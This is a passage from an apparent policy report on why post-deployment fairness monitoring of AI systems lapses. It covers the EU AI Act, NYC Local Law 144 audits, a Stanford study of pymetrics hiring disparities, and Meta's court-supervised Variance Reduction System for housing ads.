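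Staff who take on fairness work may get little credit for it. Deng and colleagues, in an earlier study that Yan and colleagues discuss, interviewed practitioners who tried to connect technical teams with other departments. The work helped their colleagues, but it was hard and went largely unrecognised because fairness was not usually part of the practitioners' formal job. If one of these people leaves, their monitoring may end without anyone deciding to end it.

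Police forces could see within weeks that the higher threshold produced fewer leads, but they had no comparable count of the people whom the lower threshold brought under suspicion by mistake. Fussey pointed out that wrong matches also divert police resources, but that effect is spread over many investigations. Operators already accept or reject each possible match, so forces could record these decisions by race, sex and age. The totals would give a rough picture of the harm, although operators can also be wrong.

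Every participant in the recommender study said they were personally interested in fairness and explicitly required to assess it. But their managers checked other requirements more often.

### Extra work and false alarms

Monitoring creates work even when nothing is wrong. In a global survey of 91 machine-learning practitioners, respondents said it added to their workload, strained resources and caused alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent alarms. They found monitoring tools complicated to set up and had trouble choosing alarm thresholds. Many still relied on manual checks, and they wanted better support for monitoring fairness.

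Ignoring fairness alarms can seem reasonable. If an organisation monitors 36 subgroups, each subgroup produces one false alarm a year, and a real problem arises once every two years, an employee who dismisses every alarm will be right 72 times out of 73.

Monitoring fairness brings difficulties that other monitoring does not. Uptime means the same thing for every service, but the recommender teams had to define fairness for each one, often for buyers and sellers with opposing interests. In a typical project they created more than five new fairness measures. Some faced thousands of user groups, with too little data to compare most of them. About half had trouble reusing colleagues' earlier measures because nobody had written down what they were for, so each new project repeated much of the work.

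The survey of 91 practitioners covered monitoring in general, including slow responses and security breaches. It supports the view that monitoring is a burden, but it does not show that anyone stopped checking for bias because of that burden. Workload is also a poor explanation for the police reversal. The higher threshold gave operators fewer possible matches to review, which should have saved them time, yet the forces still objected.

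### The risk of recording a disparity

An organisation that measures a fairness gap creates a record that a claimant might use in court or a journalist might publish. It can avoid creating that record by not measuring, although it may still be liable for the harm. According to earlier research that Yan and colleagues review, some organisations avoid assessing fairness for this reason when no law requires them to, and practitioners often come into conflict with legal teams that see measurement as a liability.

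The 11 people from the recommender teams, by contrast, had overwhelmingly positive opinions of their legal teams, which joined projects early and gave clear reasons for their decisions. Several wished that the fairness team's guidance were as clear.

Legal risk may still be important, for two reasons. First, managers and lawyers may decide against an assessment without engineers ever hearing about it. Second, the legal teams told engineers which sensitive attributes they must not use in building a system. If a company enforces such a rule by withholding the data altogether, engineers cannot compare results between groups either. The lawyers may then prevent monitoring without meaning to, and without causing a conflict that engineers would mention in an interview.

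Publishing a disparity can expose an organisation to criticism. The Home Office commissioned the NPL's test, and the results drew criticism from the ICO and from the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local police forces. If the Home Office had never tested the system, it would have avoided that criticism, and the public would probably still not know about the bias. Eight months passed between the final report and its publication. Fear of criticism may explain the delay, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the minister says the report was updated for publication in October 2025.

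The ICO objected to the delay in disclosing the bias as well as to the bias itself. An organisation therefore has a reason to report a disparity early if it expects it to become public eventually, but not if it expects nobody else to look.

### Political pressure and cuts to teams

Cuts to diversity programmes are easy to confuse with cuts to responsible-AI teams. Diversity programmes mainly concern a company's own staff and suppliers, while responsible-AI teams work on its products. In January 2025, Meta told its staff that it was ending its main diversity programmes, including diversity targets in hiring and a programme for buying from diverse suppliers. Google dropped its diversity hiring targets the following month. Neither announcement was about how the company tests or monitors its AI systems.

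The best-known cuts to responsible-AI teams came in 2022 and 2023. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work. The effect of these cuts on monitoring is unknown because there are no figures on how often the companies checked deployed systems before and after them.

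Cutting diversity programmes could indirectly weaken a company's oversight of its products. A less varied workforce may be slower to notice that a product fails for some users, and a product team may drop checks that a central team used to require. But a company can also cut these programmes without changing its product tests.

Timing helps somewhat in judging the political explanation. The review by Reuel and colleagues showed that developers' reporting on bias fell sharply in the middle of 2024, before the US presidential election in November, the cuts to diversity programmes in 2025 and the later changes in federal anti-discrimination enforcement. These events therefore cannot have started the fall, although companies may have anticipated some of them. They could have helped to keep reporting low in the first half of 2025, which would fit the model designer's remark that the company downplayed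 bias.

The cuts of 2022 and 2023 came before the fall in reporting on bias, so they remain possible causes. But average reporting held steady through 2023 and the first half of 2024. Meta's record is more consistent with the cuts being a cause. The company reported on bias in detail for Llama 2, released a few months before it split up its team, and only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. One company's record is not enough to distinguish the effect of the reorganisation from that of competition, new managers or a change in what release reports usually contain.

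Political pressure can also come from enthusiasm for a technology. The Home Office commissioned the NPL's test while it was working to increase facial recognition searches significantly, and it presents the technology as a breakthrough in catching criminals. A stricter threshold that cut leads by three quarters would have been hard to reconcile with that aim, though nothing in the published accounts shows that ministers asked for the reversal.

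### Other explanations for the apparent decline

Some organisations may only seem to have stopped looking, because the work has moved to another team. All 11 participants in the recommender study said their company had a fairness team, which usually became involved after launch. An engineer could truthfully report doing little about fairness in a live system while another team was studying it. This may explain part of the drop in CSIRO's survey, since most of its respondents worked in development.

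Moving work between teams should not affect a company's published evaluations in the same way, because a release report can include results from any team. It therefore explains the fall that Reuel and colleagues found less well, unless the new team was less willing to publish. It also does not explain the police case, because the regulator that might have taken over the scrutiny did not know there was anything to examine.

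Early corrections may also have made later checks less necessary, at least for some systems. The final stage of training greatly reduced gender stereotypes in OpenAI's models, and after that a company with a limited budget might sensibly turn to other risks. But it would first need to know that the improvement had lasted. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model before the pilot and then found different disparities, and the recommender teams kept finding biases they had not anticipated. The police upgrade of 2021 greatly increased the number of correct matches without removing the differences between groups.

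Good early results could justify checking less often, but not stopping. A sensible schedule would depend on how quickly the system and its users change. A model that its owner updates every month needs more frequent checks than one that has stayed the same for years and still serves the same people. A small gap between groups at release is little help in predicting either rate of change.

Finally, surveys may record what people call their work instead of what they do. An engineer who compares speech recognition errors across accents might call it quality control and report in a survey that the organisation does no diversity work after release. Political pressure would make this relabelling more common. Inconsistent terms could also explain why answers about monitoring in CSIRO's survey did not match answers about work after development.

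Relabelling is less likely to explain the decline in developers' reports, because the annotators scored what each evaluation tested. A test for racial stereotypes should have counted even if the developer listed it under safety. For deployed systems, an organisation that had only renamed its fairness work would be able to say when it last compared results between groups, what it found and what it changed, so researchers could settle the matter by asking each organisation these questions.

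## Legal duties to monitor and how they are enforced

Anti-discrimination laws make employers and lenders liable for some unequal results, but seldom require them to measure those results. The EU and New York City have passed laws that require checks on certain AI systems in use. However, the main duties in the EU law do not yet apply to hiring tools, and New York City has enforced its law weakly.

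### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act treats systems used in hiring, credit scoring and several other areas as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system must set up and document a way of monitoring it after release. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. He et al. consider checks for discriminatory outputs part of this duty, but point out that the Act does not specify how to design the monitoring. The Act does not set how often to monitor, which fairness measure to use, or how large a gap between groups requires action.

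The European Commission was originally going to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 replace it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation, but two providers of similar hiring tools may then monitor them very differently.

Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the provider's instructions don't include comparing groups, an employer could follow them carefully and still miss a fairness gap.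 Six months of logs would also be too little for the hypothetical employer with the screening tool, who needed about that much data for the baseline alone.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, but a fairness gap alone does not prove that anyone broke the law. As He and colleagues explain, a court may find a disadvantage lawful if the practice behind it is proportionate and has a legitimate aim. A provider that sees selection rates of 30% for one group and 21% for another may therefore be unsure whether it has to report the gap.

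For breaches of its main duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). Articles 72 and 73 are not on the list of provisions that carry these fines, but the list includes the provider's duty to run a quality management system, which must cover both monitoring and incident reports. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office can fine providers of the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model, for breaking any applicable provision, listed or not.

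### When the EU duties begin

The amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Start of the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
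| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the legislators did not postpone. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Digital Policy Alert, lists both duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. That matches the Act's general start date, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Until they apply, it is hard to say which systems a provider would have to monitor. The Commission's guidance is due three months before the rules for hiring tools begin, which also suggests that the legislators expected monitoring to start with the other high-risk duties.

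The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a provider first sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it. The exemption covers a type of system, not only the copies already sold, so an employer could buy the same tool in 2029 and neither the employer nor the provider would have to monitor it under the Act. Yet a fairness gap can grow while a model stays the same, as it did in the surgical models at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to these tools, but neither contains an equivalent of Article 72.

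Once the rules apply, equality bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents created under the Act, and that authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating a complaint could see the monitoring plan this way, though a plan that doesn't require comparing groups would be of little help.

### What the code for general-purpose models covers

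The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires their developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Discrimination is not one of the four risks, but developers must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and the code does not require regular comparisons between groups of users. If a company builds a CV-screening service on a general-purpose model, the high-risk rules will apply to that service from December 2027, as they will to any other new hiring tool.

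### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law to make companies conduct and publish such audits for commercial products. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026).

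The auditor calculates selection rates, or the equivalent for scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. The audit does not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to do anything about a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 every year and comply, although anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence.

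Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports (about 5%) and 12 notices to candidates. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a sample of 391 employers, of which 5% had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The compliance rate cannot be calculated from the 5% figure, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them use a covered tool. The rate would be about a tenth if 200 of the 391 did, and about half if only 40 did. Employers also have considerable discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by giving that role to human managers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*. Some employers may have done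 this, while others may only say they have.

The high share of favourable audits is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Researchers quoted by Consumer Reports suspected that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. They wrote that a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish results that could support a lawsuit.

### The state comptroller's review

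The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the department's enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but its website gave unclear instructions for filing them.

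*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports figures from the review. The department received two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and operators routed three correctly. City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

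Better helpline staff would probably not have produced many more complaints. A rejected applicant can tell that an employer gave no notice, but cannot see selection rates or check whether an auditor calculated them correctly. Reviewing published audits can catch calculation errors but misses employers that publish nothing. To find those employers, the city would have to ask employers which tools they use or ask vendors who their customers are.

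Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale told companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The effect on enforcement against hiring tools will depend on how much of that money and staff the department assigns to it.

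### The Stanford study of audits that hide disparities

Even an employer that complies fully may publish a misleading audit. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

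Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

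The researchers first combined all the positions, as earlier work by pymetrics had done, and found that every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately, counting it as having an adverse impact if a group failed the rule and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and adjusted for the number of positions tested.

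| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions combined | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the rate for white applicants (58.3%) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

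Combined figures can hide disparities within a type of job. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to both, the combined rate is 50% for each group, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is a perfect 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.67. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana describes roughly this pattern.

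The result is especially relevant to oversight after release because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before employers used it. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later results show that this precaution did not reliably prevent disparities among real applicants. The data do not show whether the gaps widened over time or existed from the first day of use.

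The study has other limits:

- About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count of affected people and positions too low. If the people who answered differed from those who did not, the measured gaps could also be wrong in either direction.
- The researchers did not assess whether the games identify good employees. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the roughly 40,000 extra recommendations as going to qualified candidates, but the study did not measure qualifications.
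- The applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city. The four-fifths rule is an American standard, so it was not the legal test for all of these decisions.
- The data end before New York began enforcing its law, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022. The findings may not describe the vendor's current tools.

The researchers also found that some people failed everywhere they applied. Of the applicants who tried for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have failed at all four. Repeated rejection was still more common than chance would predict when the researchers used the actual rejection rate for each position. In an earlier experiment with 108 large American employers, which did not all depend on one vendor, repeated rejection was no more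 common than chance would predict.

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A yearly audit of one employer would not reveal this dependence. Neither the four-fifths rule nor New York's law deals with it, because it is not a disparity between groups.

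### What the study implies for yearly audits

New York's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor historical data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it does not address the difference between combined and separate results. An auditor who combined all the pymetrics positions would have reported ratios of at least 0.9, and each client could have published those ratios even if its own positions failed the test. The researchers recommend measuring adverse impact for each position.

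*Applied and Filtered* reaches a similar conclusion from an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio between the sexes was 0.786, just below the four-fifths limit. The audit also found salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors, though employers' pay decisions could have caused those. The paper argues that such hidden disparities are typical of AI-assisted decisions, but an audit of one agency is limited evidence for such a general claim.

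Testing each job separately requires enough applicants for each one. Even in the Stanford data, with an average of 2,404 applications per position, the researchers could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An employer with 40 applicants for a job would learn little from testing that job alone. It could combine similar jobs and publish the results for each kind of job alongside the overall figure.

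Combining a whole year's data can also hide a recent fault. Suppose the hypothetical employer's faulty update had arrived at the start of week 40 instead of week 13. Group B's selection rate would have been 27% for 39 weeks and 21% for 13, an average of 25.5%. Because that is 85% of group A's 30% rate, the tool would pass the four-fifths rule for the year, even though the version in use on the day of the audit would be selecting group B at only 70% of group A's rate. An auditor could catch this by reporting the latest quarter and each version of the model separately.

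### California and Colorado

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing anti-discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers remain liable for discrimination even if software made or influenced the decision, according to PYMNTS. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but a judge can consider how recent and thorough any tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that tested its tool only once, before release, would have a weaker defence than one that kept testing. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, compared with six months in the EU.

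California has also addressed the conduct of auditors. *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* (Belsky, October 2026) reports on SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills central to the state's effort to create independent oversight of AI at work. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 provided for auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 provided for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Such measures could make audits more trustworthy, but the employers with most to hide may never commission one unless another law requires it.

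Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to requiring continuous oversight. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to review each system for discrimination at least once a year, report any they found to the attorney general within 90 days, and assess the system's effects every year and after any substantial change. Violations could have cost up to $20,000 each. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the 2024 text may not reflect an employer's current duties.

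### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to disadvantage anyone. This matters for AI because a model can produce unequal results, as the pymetrics games did, without using race or sex.

In April 2024, nine federal agencies committed to applying existing law to automated systems. Their statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), lists unrepresentative data, opaque models and use in unsuitable settings as possible sources of discrimination. It also refers to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on how AI can create a disparate impact. Although the statement did not create a duty to monitor,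 it gave companies a reason to do so, because a federal agency might investigate their results.

A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

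The order's main objections are that the theory creates a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued, and therefore conflicts with equal treatment and selection on merit. A separate December 2025 order on state AI laws applied similar reasoning to Colorado's law, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

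The second argument is the strongest. A company that fears lawsuits over any gap has an incentive to close it the quickest way, which may be to set a separate threshold for each group. But the presumption is weaker than the order implies. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, so a screening test that predicts performance may be lawful despite a gap. Monitoring also helps an employer find unjustified gaps, such as those an update caused by mistake, and the employer can correct these without treating anyone differently by race.

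An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker rejected for more than 100 positions alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. This gives vendors a reason to monitor their tools, although Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm still bears the legal risk. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

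Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for an agency that can investigate on its own initiative, because an applicant must suspect discrimination before obtaining the data that would reveal it. Bommasani and colleagues could find the disparities because pymetrics gave them data on millions of applications and agreed that it could not veto their research.

### Whether legal duties produce more than paperwork

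New York's experience supports the criticism that monitoring laws mainly produce paperwork. Few employers published audits, and the comptroller's staff found potential problems in many of the audits that city officials had accepted. The required statistics can also hide large disparities, and an employer can treat a yearly report as the end of its responsibility.

The risk of a penalty may be too low to change this. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe up to $374,000. If it thought the chance of getting caught was 1 in 100, the expected fine would be $3,740. It might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more, and so prefer not to publish an audit.

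There is also evidence that companies evaluate their systems when they have to. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits under the New York law by early November 2024, despite the low risk of a penalty. Some of these companies may have audited their tools without the law, but they would have had little reason to publish the results. The developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that disclosures, such as those about training data, were often a low priority unless they were needed for product adoption or regulatory compliance. This suggests that rules affect what companies report, though it does not concern monitoring for bias specifically.

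These findings are compatible, because a company can comply with the law by calculating a number that isn't useful. New York required overall ratios once a year, and the employers that complied supplied them. Gerchick and colleagues had great difficulty finding the audits and extracting their contents. A public register of covered tools would make this easier and let researchers calculate the actual compliance rate. Fisher Phillips describes proposals in the state legislature that would close the loophole for human decision-makers and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Those changes would bring more employers under the law and raise the cost of ignoring it, but auditors would still need to report results by position and by period to reveal the disparities that the Stanford study found.

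## Arrangements that keep monitoring going

New York City's audit law requires employers to publish a fairness figure but sets no minimum for it. In 2022 Meta accepted stricter terms for housing advertisements in the United States. It had to measure who saw the ads, keep the mismatch between groups below a set limit for most ads, and report the results every four months until mid-2026.

### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

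An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect how an ad spreads across demographic groups even if the advertiser cannot target by gender, age or zip code. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Meta had already limited the targeting options for housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later audit of two of Meta's audience tools still found demographic bias, so limiting advertisers' options had not controlled who saw the ads.

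In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in what it called its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

The penalty was so small that it could hardly have changed Meta's behaviour. The more important terms required Meta to build a system that corrects who sees housing ads, and to submit to court oversight. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and Meta launched the system.

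### How the system steers an advertisement

Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the mismatch between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, not the statistical measure of the same name. The comparison starts from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group *g*, *E* is the group's share of all the impressions (individual showings of ads) that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and *D* is its share of the impressions of this particular ad:

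$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men account for 50% of the eligible impressions but 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10%, meaning a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to remove the mismatch.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not store their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code, a form of proxy inference. It sorts people into four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

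The correction happens in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Meta's software gives each competing ad a total value:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is how likely the system thinks the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. It can introduce a skew because the software may predict that one group is more likely to click. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05, for a total value of 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25. A rival ad worth 0.27 would win. If the system multiplies the housing ad's bid by 1.2, its value rises to 0.29 and the user sees it instead.

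The part of the software that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but not the user's race or sex. It predicts which change would bring the ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The whole monitoring loop runs by itself while the ad is live, so nobody has to notice an alarm or find time to respond to it. This removes one of the common reasons monitoring lapses.

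### The targets and the reported results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same until the end of the agreement. Guidehouse, the consultancy that serves as outside reviewer, gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

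| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions, by between 3.5 and 8 percentage points.

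These targets allow large disparities, especially for small groups. Suppose Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions. If an ad reached no Black users and other people saw correspondingly more of it, its variance would be 10%, and it would still count towards the target. The 5% threshold would guarantee Black users at least half their share, but almost a third of the larger ads exceeded that threshold for race in 2024. Even with two groups of equal size, a variance of 10% allows a 60 to 40 split, which gives one group two thirds as many impressions as the other, well below the four-fifths threshold used in hiring. The published coverage figures do not show how many ads came near these extremes.

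### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, so they could work out who had seen each ad. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. With three audiences for each ad, and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs.

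Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was usually under 5% even without the system, so there was less to correct.

This result is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads will tend to lie close to their own average. But the six ads appealed to very different people, and with the system on they all reached a similar racial mix, which would be hard to explain unless the system was working.

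On average, an ad with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. For the hair product, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, both of the groups they compared saw less of the ad in four of the six pairs. This is levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off without helping the other.

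Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In 36 comparisons, this nearly always reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. The lower reach therefore comes from Meta's design and is not necessary for fairness. Ordinary advertisers could not copy the method, because they rarely know the race of their audience and the settlement bars Meta from letting them target housing ads by race. Meta could split the budgets itself using the estimates it already makes, but it would then be using each person's estimated race to assign them to a campaign, which the current system avoids.

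### Meeting a target without widening access

Critics often warn that a company given a numerical target will meet it while the harm continues elsewhere. Imana and colleagues found several ways the settlement allows this.

The variance measure counts impressions instead of people. If an ad for a home appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. If they also have equal shares of the eligible impressions, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Counting the people reached in each group would fix this.

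Coverage also gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. The researchers illustrated the effect with about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which stood in for housing ads and had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 10% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss the threshold. Those ads would account for about 19% of impressions if they were chosen at random, but 79% if they were the ads with the most impressions.

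There is no evidence that Meta has exempted its biggest advertisers. Guidehouse reported higher coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that includes smaller ads, and an exemption would produce the opposite pattern. But an ad with just over 1,000 impressions is still small, so the comparison does not rule out worse results among the very largest ads. Guidehouse could settle the question with data it already receives by publishing the share of impressions, as well as the share of ads, that meet each threshold.

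Discrimination that the targets don't cover can continue unmeasured. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) points out that the system covers neither disability nor national origin. It also treats race and sex separately, so an ad could reach the right shares of women and of Black users but still too few Black women. Ebadolahi would extend such systems to education, insurance and health care, forbid levelling down, and require platforms to give outside auditors the data they need.

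These weaknesses are reasons to write better targets. Before the settlement, nobody outside Meta received regular figures on who saw housing ads. Outsiders can see the loopholes only because the settlement defines its measures precisely enough for them to examine.

### A reviewer chosen and paid by Meta

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. A reviewer paid by the company it reviews may hesitate to criticise it. In its 2024 report, Guidehouse made six observations about Meta's method and concluded that none affected its finding that Meta had complied.

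That is not strong evidence of leniency, because Guidehouse published calculations that others can check. It noticed, for example, that Meta excludes some impressions because it cannot estimate the user's race or does not know their sex. Guidehouse tested the effect by counting every seriously affected ad as a failure, along with ads for which Meta had sampled too few users. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target.

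The greater problem is how little data the reviewer sees. Guidehouse receives totals for each ad and recalculates the variance and coverage from them. In 2024 its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It also ran Meta's software on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads to check that the sampling and race estimates worked. If Meta had miscounted who saw the real ads, both checks could have missed the error. A reviewer paid by the government could have missed it too if it had received the same data.

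The Justice Department announced in 2023 that Meta must give the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes over what that includes. Yet Guidehouse reported that individual-level data for the period under review were not available.

A reviewer could run test ads every four months as an independent check on Meta's own figures. The 36 pairs of ads that Imana and colleagues ran cost at most $1,440, not counting the researchers' time. The reviewer could also collect cost data, which Guidehouse does not receive. Such data showed that advertisers were paying for the correction.

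### What happens without an obligation

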